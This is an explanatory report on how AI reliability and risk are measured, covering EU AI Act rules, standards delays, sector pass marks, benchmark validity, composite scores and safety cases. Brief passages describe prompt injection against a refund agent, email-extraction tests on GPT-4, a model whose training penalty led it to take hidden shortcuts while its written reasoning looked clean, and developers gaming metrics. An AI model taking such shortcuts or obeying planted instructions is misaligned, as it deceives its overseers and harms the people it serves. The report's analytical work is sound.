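The EU's AI Act places its strictest product requirements on high-risk systems. The list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so it covers the loan model. It doesn't include handling refunds, so an ordinary shop's refund agent falls outside the following articles:

- Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose.
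- Article 12 requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.
- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the metrics used and, where applicable, how the system can help explain its output.
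- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects. It also tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

The Act thus requires a provider to have metrics and a pass mark but does not specify either. Its logging rules are specific only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, so they don't list what the loan model's log must contain. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires the log to record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

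Providers and deployers generally have to keep the logs for at least six months, while banks keep them as part of the records that financial law requires. Six months would be too short to compare the loan model's estimates with the outcomes, because many defaults happen later.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that are based on a high-risk system's output and significantly affect them. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't specify how to test whether the explanation accurately reflects the model.

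### Missed deadlines and new dates

The Act leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request, and the Commission then decides whether to list them in the EU's Official Journal. Providers who follow a listed standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. According to the Commission, public authorities then have the burden of proving that a system does not comply. The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including logging, transparency, accuracy and robustness.

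The Commission first requested the standards in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. According to the catalogue entry for the logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the text was due to go out for comment on 12 February 2025. It went out on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that some governments wanted to freeze parts of the Act until the standards were ready, because companies could not comply without clear technical benchmarks. Meanwhile, the Commission began drafting fallback guidelines.

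The EU then postponed the duties through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original date for most high-risk systems. National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved to 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives the delayed standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

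CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard, which covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its start as a harmonised standard to 14 October. At the end of October it was the only harmonised standard for the AI Act. It applies to the organisation that provides the AI system. Following it does not give the loan model's supplier a presumption that the model's logs meet Article 12 or that its accuracy meets Article 15.

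| Subject | Article | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Harmonised since October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Sent out for comment as a draft of May 2026 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Sent out for comment in May 2026, publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In preparation in July 2026 |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18229-4 | Registered as a separate project in August 2026 |
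| Robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-5 | Registered as a separate project in August 2026 |

The last two dates come from *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from DIN, the German standards body. These dates may reflect a reorganisation of existing work more than the start of new work, since the committee had already split a planned document on logging, transparency and human oversight into three. Still, the standards closest to the reliability metrics appear to be the furthest behind.

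The schedule for logging is tight even without further delays. EN 18286 reached the Official Journal about three months after its adoption. If the logging standard appears on 30 May 2027 and takes as long, it will become a harmonised standard around the start of September. The loan model's supplier would then have three months to adapt its software. A supplier may comply without a harmonised standard, but it must then make its own case that its logs are sufficient.

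### The drafts on logging and risk management

The logging draft defines traceability as the ability to trace an AI system and its history, then adds a narrower meaning for Article 12. The logs must make it possible to reconstruct how the system was functioning in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This narrower meaning resembles auditability because it concerns whether the records can support a verdict on the system.

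This verdict is limited, though. A log showing that the approved version of the loan model scored an ordinary consumer application would be enough to answer both questions, even if a clerk had mistyped the applicant's income or nobody could say which data the supplier had used for training.

CEN-CENELEC's draft also contains "traceability levels", which add duties depending on how the provider answers questions about the hazardous situations it has identified. They are not scores like the share of unbroken chains. If the harm would be irreversible, for example, the provider has to ensure that logs are kept until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. An applicant who loses a house because of a wrongful refusal can't get it back, and a pattern of discrimination may take years to show up in the statistics. For such harms, the draft would require the loan model's logs to be kept for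 much longer than six months.

The draft defines an "event" to include an expected change that does not occur. If an employee has to approve a payment and doesn't, the missing approval is an event, which the log could record. This would help an assessor distinguish a missing approval from a missing record, but only if the software can determine when an approval is due.

The draft defines "integrity" as accuracy and completeness, whereas the integrity levels for agent logs measure protection against tampering. A signed log with a mistyped income would reach the highest of those levels but lack integrity as the draft defines it. An assessor comparing two integrity claims therefore has to check which definition each uses.

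The European draft is meant to work together with the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970. Smith (2026) writes in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while the European one connects it to the Act and provides the basis for the presumption of compliance. A supplier outside Europe could therefore use much of the same logging design in its home market, but it would not have the same legal effect there.

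CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. It requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two providers of loan models could therefore both follow it and accept very different rates of wrongful refusal.

The draft also defines harm narrowly, as injury to people's health, interference with their fundamental rights, and damage to property only where it can affect health, safety or rights. The draft is not intended for managing the risks that organisations face, so unlawful discrimination against applicants counts as harm but the bank's losses from defaults don't. A bank that rates the severity of errors by their cost to the bank can't reuse those ratings for the Act.

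### Who writes the standards

Because a harmonised standard shifts the burden of proof, its drafters influence how much evidence a provider must keep. If the final logging standard left out a type of event, an authority that wanted it logged would have to show that Article 12 requires it. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the lobbying monitor Corporate Europe Observatory, found that the bodies drafting the AI standards were heavily skewed towards the technology industry. The group later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings, and to balance the committees better.

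The European Commission replied that it had seven officials registered as observers on the committee and would review every finished standard before listing it. But the department in charge does not directly receive the working group's minutes and has no documents showing who the experts work for. The Commission can refuse to list a standard that falls short of the law, but it does not believe it has the power to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements.

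*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November by the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. Anjinho accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards and is working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged it to use the means it has to make standards bodies more transparent, and made further suggestions. The suggestions do not bind the Commission, so outsiders may still be unable to find out whose experts argued for a particular logging rule.

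### Banking, medical devices and cars

Some sectors had standards for measuring failure long before the AI Act. These standards differ in what they count, and a few set numerical pass marks.

| | Banking | Medical devices | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | A wrong forecast of default, often defined as 90 days overdue | A diagnosis that differs from a reference diagnosis | A collision or an unsafe manoeuvre |
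| Who needs the explanation | The refused applicant, the bank's model reviewers and the supervisor | The clinician and the patient | The crash investigator |
| What companies have to record | Applications and decisions (for 25 months for US consumer credit) | Complaints, injuries and malfunctions | Who was driving, take-over requests, emergency manoeuvres, collisions |
| Numerical pass mark | For trading models, but not for credit scores | Separately for each product | For some manoeuvres |

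Bank supervisors use a clear pass mark for models that forecast trading losses. Under the international Basel rules, the bank forecasts a daily loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days, then counts the days on which it does so over 250 trading days. Four or fewer such days put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone, where the multiplier that sets the bank's capital requirement rises by a third.

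Even this rule misclassifies some models. Losses will exceed a correct model's forecast five or more times in about 11% of years, which takes the model out of the green zone. A model with a true exceedance rate of 2%, twice what it should be, will stay in the green zone about 44% of the time. The Basel Committee accepted this trade-off between the two errors and made the penalty increase in steps.

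Credit scores are harder to test this way because a default may take years to occur, while trading losses are known the next day. Defaults in the same year are also correlated. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, US supervisors asked banks to examine a model's design, monitor its performance and compare its forecasts with outcomes, but they set no minimum score for a model to meet.

In medicine, regulators and manufacturers often agree on a pass mark for a single product. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. Before a trial with 900 patients, its developers set targets of 85% for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The results were 87.2% and 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity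 ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could have been below the target, and the device would have failed under a rule that required the lower end of the interval to meet it.

The FDA has also addressed updates, which can make old test results unreliable. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can have planned changes to an AI device authorised in advance. The manufacturer must specify how it will test each change and what result the new version must achieve. Under this route, the FDA requires a pass mark to be set in advance, but the manufacturer proposes its value.

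Cars have the most precise rule of the three. UN Regulation 157, which applies in Europe and Japan among other places, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. If a slower car cuts in ahead, the system has to avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The rule also requires that the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The formula follows from physics:

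1. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs v²/12 metres to lose a speed difference of v.
2. At that speed difference, v²/12 metres corresponds to v/12 seconds.
3. The system gets another 0.35 seconds before braking takes full effect.

At a speed difference of 12 m/s (43 km/h), the limit is 1.35 seconds, or a gap of 16.2 metres. This rule requires the system to avoid a collision if the other car cuts in 20 metres ahead, but not if it cuts in 14 metres ahead. No comparable formula could determine which applicants a bank's model must accept, because a person's future income can't be calculated the way a braking distance can.

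The same regulation requires a recorder that stores when the system switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, and when it made an emergency manoeuvre. An investigator can use these records to establish whether the driver or the system was driving. The required entries don't show why a system failed to recognise a car, so even a complete log may not be enough to determine the cause of a crash.

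The AI Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own legislation. Aviation also has numerical targets for catastrophic failures per flight hour. In all these sectors, the numerical targets concern outcomes, and no sector has one for how faithful an explanation has to be.

### Common metrics or metrics for each context

One proposal is that every supplier should report the same small set of metrics, whatever the system. Without a common set, a supplier can choose whichever figure makes its product look best. For example, it could advertise how often its agent succeeds at least once in three attempts and leave out how often it succeeds in all three. A buyer comparing two agents then couldn't tell whether their figures measured the same thing.

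Common definitions would also let companies pool their evidence. If 50 shops each test their agent on 1,000 complaints and find no failures, each shop can claim a failure rate below 0.3%. Together they have 50,000 tests without a failure, enough to claim an average rate across the shops below 0.006%. This works only if all the shops define "failure" the same way and their tests are independent. The average also doesn't show the failure rate of a single shop that differs from the rest.

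The main objection is that the importance of an error depends on where it happens. The ranking of the two loan models above depended on the cost of a missed default. Mukundan and colleagues' argument that whoever chooses a composite index's weights decides what it represents also applies here. Some metrics don't transfer at all. For example, outcome consistency is informative for the refund agent but almost meaningless for a fixed scoring formula.

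Even with an agreed formula, a shared threshold can mislead if it ignores sample size. US employment guidelines of 1978 treated a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer selects three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, which is below the threshold, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1. If another employer selects 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,410 of 10,000 women, the ratio is just above the threshold, but the gap is almost certainly not due to chance.

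Common metrics give developers a target to train on, which would make the scores less meaningful. Keeping the test cases secret and replacing them regularly would help, but replacing them makes results from different years harder to compare.

Most of these objections concern weights and pass marks, and are much weaker against a shared vocabulary, test procedure and reporting format. Every supplier could report the number of tests, the number of failures at each level of severity, the model version, and the share of sampled decisions that an outsider could trace within a working day. The shop and the bank could both report this way, and readers could apply their own weights. Each sector would still need its own definitions of severity, since a €500 error usually matters more to a pensioner than to a wholesaler.

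An organisation that sets its own pass mark may choose it after seeing the result. Article 9 addresses this risk by requiring thresholds in advance, but it doesn't address whose interests the threshold serves. The shop loses its own money when the agent overpays a refund, so it has good reason to set a sensible tolerance for that error. The bank's applicants suffer most of the harm from a wrongful refusal and have no say in the threshold. The case for a regulator to set a minimum is therefore stronger for wrongful refusals than for overpaid refunds, even if the right number is equally hard to find.

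## Whether the metrics say anything about actual risk

A system can meet every pass mark in a standard and still be risky if its scores have little to do with what goes wrong in use. A score reflects risk only if the metric measures the property it is named after, the property affects how likely failures are, how large they are, or how often someone detects them, and those failures cause harm where the system operates.

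Suppose the shop measures how often its refund agent changes a decision when testers reword a complaint. If the testers' wording is unlike anything customers write, the score doesn't measure robustness in practice. If the agent only switches between a refund and a replacement of equal value, the changed decisions aren't failures. And if the payment software rejects any refund above the price of the order, the failures that do occur cost the shop little.

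*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) requires that a difference between two models' values on a risk metric indicate something meaningful about their risk.

### How each property affects risk

Reliability bears directly on the probability of harm, while the other four properties mostly reduce risk through people who use the information.

| Property | Who has to act | What can improve |
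|---|---|---|
| Traceability | An employee who follows a wrong refund back to its source | The shop repairs the damage sooner and avoids repeats. |
| Auditability | An auditor, regulator or court | Someone bears the blame, which gives the shop a reason to prevent failures. |
| Interpretability | An engineer who inspects the model before release | The engineer removes a flaw before it affects customers. |
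| Explainability | A reviewer or a refused applicant | Someone corrects an individual decision. |

According to Piorkowski and colleagues, explanations can reduce the risk of a bad decision because they let people reason about the decision and correct it based on considerations outside the model's competence. This requires someone to read the explanation, and even that may not be enough. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see the model's coefficients were worse at correcting its biggest error than people who could not.

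The same applies to the bank. If it wrongly refuses 200 applicants because their records contain mistakes, and 10 of them ask it to check, better explanations can help those 10 and may lead a few more to recognise the mistake and complain. They don't help applicants who throw the refusal letter away, even if the letter accurately explains the decision.

### Expected loss for the refund agent

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much each metric matters. The agent handles 10,000 requests a month and gets 2% of them wrong. Employees check every refund before payment and catch 80% of the errors. Each error they miss costs €50.

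expected loss = requests × failure rate × (1 − share caught) × loss per missed error

This gives a loss of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 50 = €2,000 a month. Without review, the loss would be €10,000, so review saves €8,000 before wages. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Better value | Loss | Worse value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate (2%) | 1% | €1,000 | 3% | €3,000 |
| Share caught (80%) | 90% | €1,000 | 70% | €3,000 |
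| Loss per missed error (€50) | €25 | €1,000 | €75 | €3,000 |

Catching another 10 percentage points of the errors reduces the loss here as much as halving the failure rate. The larger the share of errors the reviewers catch, the more precisely the shop has to measure that share. If it believes they catch 95% and they really catch 90%, the actual loss is twice the estimate.

Explainability affects the share of errors caught, which is the share of refunds that employees review multiplied by the share of errors they notice in those refunds. Suppose more faithful explanations raise the share they notice from 80% to 90%. The explainability score would be the same however many refunds employees review, but the savings would differ. If employees review every refund, the explanations save €1,000 a month. If they review one in ten, the share caught rises from 8% to 9%, and the explanations save €100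 a month. If they review none, the explanations save nothing.

In this example, the agent also causes a rare large loss. Once in a million requests, it emails the shop's customer file to a stranger, which costs €200,000 in compensation and fines. Nobody catches this, because the employees who check refunds don't see the agent's emails. The expected loss rises by 10,000 × 0.000001 × €200,000 = €2,000 a month, which doubles it to €4,000.

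| Change | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|
| None | €4,000 |
| Failure rate for refunds falls from 2% to 1% | €3,000 |
| Reviewers catch 90% instead of 80% | €3,000 |
| Good records halve the cost of a leak | €3,000 |
| The leak is ten times as likely (1 in 100,000) | €22,000 |

The result now depends most on the leak rate, which the shop can't measure. Even 30,000 tests without a leak would only show that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, which still allows an expected loss of €200,000 a month. The shop can't learn the rate from its accounts either, because at one in a million there is an 89% chance of a year without a leak. Removing the agent's access to the customer file would help more than measuring its refund decisions more precisely.

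### What reviews of benchmarks have found

The calculation assumes that a system with a measured failure rate of 2% will also fail 2% of the time in use. Most of the evidence on whether such scores can be trusted concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato et al., 2025), written for the European Commission's research centre, reviews about 100 studies critical of benchmarks. A recurring finding is that many benchmarks don't measure what their makers claim. In one case, a model appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to recognise the drain that doctors insert to treat them. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. The review also cites a finding that there were practically no benchmarks for explainability.

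Eriksson and colleagues selected papers whose main purpose was criticism, so their review shows what can go wrong rather than how often it does. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, provide a better basis for estimating that. Twenty-nine experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences:

- 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to.
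- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are approximate. When two experts assessed the same article, their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.52, where 1 is perfect. When evidence is missing, a buyer can't tell whether the benchmark is good or bad.

Risk depends on both probability and severity, but most safety benchmarks also don't distinguish levels of severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 of them. In 79%, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Most would therefore count a €5 error and a leaked customer file as one failure each.

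A benchmark's result can depend more on the scoring rule than on the system under test. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) scored answers to the questions from five benchmarks of harmful answers, using all five benchmarks' scoring methods on each set. For one set, the benchmark's own method rated 97% of the answers unsafe. Another benchmark's method rated 12% of the same answers unsafe, because it counted only answers with specific harmful details.

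Across 13 models, switching the scoring method changed the results more than switching the questions did, although Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this suggestive because the sample is small. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but one model in the middle moved by as many as nine places. A buyer choosing between similar models needs the ranking to be dependable in the middle.

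### Safety scores and general capability

A safety score might also rise simply because models are becoming more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this in three steps:

1. They collected the results of dozens of models on general tests, such as mathematics and reading comprehension.
2. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that best captures the differences between models.
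3. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark.

Two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with general capability. The capability tests correlated with one another at an average of 0.68, so these two safety benchmarks were about as strongly related to capability as the capability tests were to one another. A developer could train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

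Later results are mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models turn to dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability with LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes. Ren and colleagues had used the same ranking, under an earlier name, as one of their two alignment benchmarks, so researchers evidently disagree about whether it measures capability or alignment.

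The answer can even depend on how one scores a single benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, in which a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. Models' average accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with their scores on a general knowledge test, while the share of safe records they recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16 with that test.

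A metric that correlates with capability can still be useful for risk assessment. If a more capable agent pays fewer wrong refunds, the shop loses less money, whatever the reason for the improvement. But as Ren and colleagues note, more capable systems can also do more harm when someone misuses them. An assessor should therefore check whether a score concerns accidents or misuse before treating a higher score as a sign of lower risk.

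Wang and colleagues also tested whether safety scores help predict success in simulated retail tasks, which is close to what the shop needs to know. After accounting for general knowledge, they detected no relation between success and any of three safety scores. But with only about 20 models, they could reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.6 or more, so they may have missed a weaker but useful one.

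### Scores and incidents

There seems to be no study showing that systems with better scores on metrics of the five properties cause fewer incidents. The closest evidence compares benchmark scores with behaviour after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a study in which error-prone models had benchmark scores similar to those of more reliable ones. In another, medical models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. These studies show that a good score doesn't guarantee safe or reliable behaviour, but they don't measure how much a better score lowers the risk.

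Public incident databases can't easily fill this gap. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), they contain only what someone has published or volunteered, mostly in general terms. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the two best-known databases, which also define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database counts alleged harm and near harm, while the OECD's monitor counts events that led to harm and has a separate category for events that could plausibly have led to it.

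The larger problem is that the number of uses is missing. A newspaper reports that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but not how many conversations the chatbot had that month. The company has this figure but little reason to publish it, and often nobody outside the company knows which model version was involved. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. OpenAI's systems are also among the most widely used, so this doesn't show that they are more dangerous per use. According to the study, its sources depend on media coverage, which overrepresents large, English-speaking companies.

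Even with usage counts, a comparison would need a lot of data. Suppose one agent causes a reportable incident once in 100,000 requests and a better-scoring one half as often. Researchers would need about 4.6 million requests to each agent to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. They would expect 46 incidents from the first agent and 23 from the second. A single shop with 10,000 requests a month would need 38 years to collect that many requests for each agent.

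### Composite scores

Buyers who can't interpret a dozen metrics often want one overall score. Wang and colleagues tested the agents in this table. The first column of scores measures how well an agent resists instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads. The second measures how far the agent avoids carrying out harmful tasks. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The last two columns combine these scores into composites.

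| Model | Hidden instructions | Harmful tasks | Weights 50/50 | Weights 30/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

With equal weights, GPT-4.1-nano ranks ahead of Llama-3.1-8B, but the order reverses if hidden instructions count for less than about 43% of the total. The shop should care most about hidden instructions, where Llama-3.1-8B is weak, because its refund agent reads messages from strangers, some of whom would like to slip in an instruction to pay. A company offering a general assistant to the public might give more weight to harmful tasks. A composite score with either weighting would hide the weakness that each buyer needs to know about.

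The individual scores also need careful interpretation. The score for harmful tasks rises whenever an agent fails to complete a task, so a high score can reflect incompetence as well as refusal.

Composite scores are common even where their makers know that the components diverge. *DeepSight* (2026) ranks 14 models by an overall safety score, although none leads on every dimension. A single benchmark can also combine several traits without appearing to. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench, a widely used test of whether models decline harmful requests, and found that several underlying traits predicted the models' answers far better than a single trait did. Two models with the same total may therefore refuse different requests.

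One way to avoid weights is to report the worst result. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, describe how their audit firm does this. They illustrate it with published tests of an old version of GPT-4, in which testers put email addresses into the model's context and tried to make it reveal them:

| Test | Addresses revealed | Severity (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
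| A plain request | 0% | 1 |
| One example of a model revealing an address | 51% | 4 |
| Three such examples | 84% | 5 |

Reporting only the 45% average would hide both the model's perfect result on plain requests and its sharp drop under light pressure. The firm grades by the highest severity, so the model gets an E, the lowest grade. A label records that more than one test found a serious problem.

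The rule still depends on judgement. Severity 5 starts at a rate of 60% for addresses that a user has just typed in, but at 30% for personal data that the model memorised in training, because users don't know that they are exposed. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call these bands a first calibration. The worst result also depends on how hard the testers try, so a more thorough audit can lower the grade but not raise it. The grade doesn't measure how often real users supply three examples of a leak, which the shop would need to know to estimate its losses.

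### Metrics as targets

A metric can stop being useful once people have a reason to change the number. Eriksson and colleagues cite Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows how this can happen even to a metric both sides consider informative.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and its logarithm is the model's loss. A model that gives every actual next token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Pachocki suggested "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach an agreed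 milestone.

An early objection to the formula, made in Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), was that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one splits the text into 150 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6. A limit of 0.7 would stop only the second model. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference if both developers use the same text.

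Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after its initial training on text, but saw three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details:

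- Loss misses what models learn later through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and receive rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic's capability score is 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
- Developers can manipulate it. By changing how they train, they can make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost.
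- A limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce behaviour that people didn't intend. Anthropic says that flawed training tasks of this kind contributed to some recent incidents.

The first drawback would exist even if everyone were honest, while the other two arise only because of the limit. Kaplan suggests also tracking models' capability after all training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. A developer would find it harder to manipulate several measures at once, though each could still become a target. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one such metric, which is compatible with Kaplan's view because both would use it alongside others.

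Metrics for the five properties can fail in the same way, as when a misapplied penalty at Google made a model's written reasoning look cleaner while the model took more hidden shortcuts. The shop could create a similar problem without any AI training. Suppose it requires employees to decide on every refund within ten seconds. They still review every refund, so the reported share of refunds reviewed stays at 100%. But they notice 30% of errors instead of 80%, and monthly losses from wrong refunds rise from €2,000 to €7,000.

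Some metrics are easy to exploit from the start. R-Judge's official score combines precision and recall for the label "unsafe". Wang and colleagues show that a model that calls every record unsafe scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. A supplier of monitoring software could reach that score with a program that never reads the records. Before setting a target, an assessor can check for such shortcuts by calculating the score of a system that always gives the same answer.

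### Risk models that use metrics as inputs

One response to these problems is to treat a score as one of several inputs to a risk estimate, rather than as a measure of risk itself. Yu and colleagues start by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxicity, a difference of about a factor of two. But requests involving hate or toxicity were also almost three times as common in a collection of real conversations, so their estimated number of failures per query was six times as high.

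They then estimate what copyright violations might cost a medium-sized platform in a year:

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Share of relevant attacks on which the model fails | 0.6% |
| Share of queries that are such attacks | 1% |
| Share of violations that lead to a legal claim | 0.2% |
| Queries per year | 3.6 million |
| Damages per claim | $31,591 |

The product is about $14,000. Only the first factor comes from a benchmark. Yu and colleagues use damages of $2.9 million per claim as a severe case, which raises the result to about $1.25 million. The platform would therefore gain more from better information about lawsuits than from a more precise benchmark. They present the result as an illustration accurate to an order of magnitude, not as a prediction. To test such estimates, a platform would have to compare them with its actual legal costs over several years.

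Their other example shows that models with equal scores can differ greatly in potential harm. They tested how chatbots respond to teenagers who describe a suicide attempt. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for OpenAI's model, mainly because far more teenagers use it. This estimate relies on assumptions about how often teenagers seek such advice and isn't based on observed cases of harm.

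Where data are missing, experts can supply estimates. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from an international conference, lists methods that nuclear safety and other fields already use. One is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Suppose three experts put the chance that the refund agent leaks the customer file at 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million requests. The expected loss from leaks is then €20,000, €2,000 or €200 a month. The shop can't tell from the model which expert is right, but it can see that this disagreement matters far more than whether reviewers catch 80% or 85% of wrong refunds.

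These methods have a long record in other industries, but according to the *Singapore Consensus*, they were not yet widely used for AI in 2025. Their record may not fully carry over to AI, because reactor experts can draw on decades of failures in similar equipment and nobody has that much experience with refund agents.

### Risk indicators and safety cases

A key risk indicator is a measurement that triggers an action when it crosses a threshold. It doesn't require an estimate of expected loss. For example, the shop could reword 200 complaints a week and, if the agent changes its decision on more than 5% of them, send all refunds above €50 to an employee.

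Even a valid indicator will sometimes give the wrong signal. If the true rate of changed decisions is 3%, the weekly sample will exceed the threshold by chance in about 4% of weeks, or twice a year. If the rate doubles to 6%, the sample will exceed the threshold in about two weeks out of three. The shop can improve both figures with a larger sample, but it can't tell from them whether changed decisions lead to losses.

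AI developers already use thresholds of this kind. The *Singapore Consensus* notes, for example, that a developer may treat a model's ability to substantially assist cyberattacks as an unacceptable risk. It also warns that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Developers therefore have more reason to act when a model crosses a threshold than to relax when it doesn't. How well these thresholds predict harm remains largely untested, partly because a developer that acts on a warning may prevent the harm that would have confirmed it.

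A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. For the refund agent, the main claim might be that wrong refunds will cost less than €5,000 a month. Four supporting claims would be enough:

1. The agent handles at most 10,000 requests a month.
2. It gets at most 2% of them wrong.
3. Reviewers catch at least 80% of the errors.
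4. The payment software rejects any refund above €100.

If all four claims hold and no error costs more than the refund, the expected loss is at most 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 100 = €4,000. Each metric then has a defined role, and a reader can see which claim to challenge. But the uncertainty in the claims adds up. If the software enforces the limits on requests and payments, and the shop is 95% confident in each of the other two claims, the shop can be only 90% confident that both are true, unless it knows more about how the two errors are related.

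The argument also doesn't cover the leaked customer file, because its author considered only refunds. A safety case covers only the hazards its author identifies. The *Singapore Consensus* treats the methods for building safety cases as a subject for further research, and there is little evidence yet on how often safety cases for AI systems turn out to be wrong.

### Research on measurement

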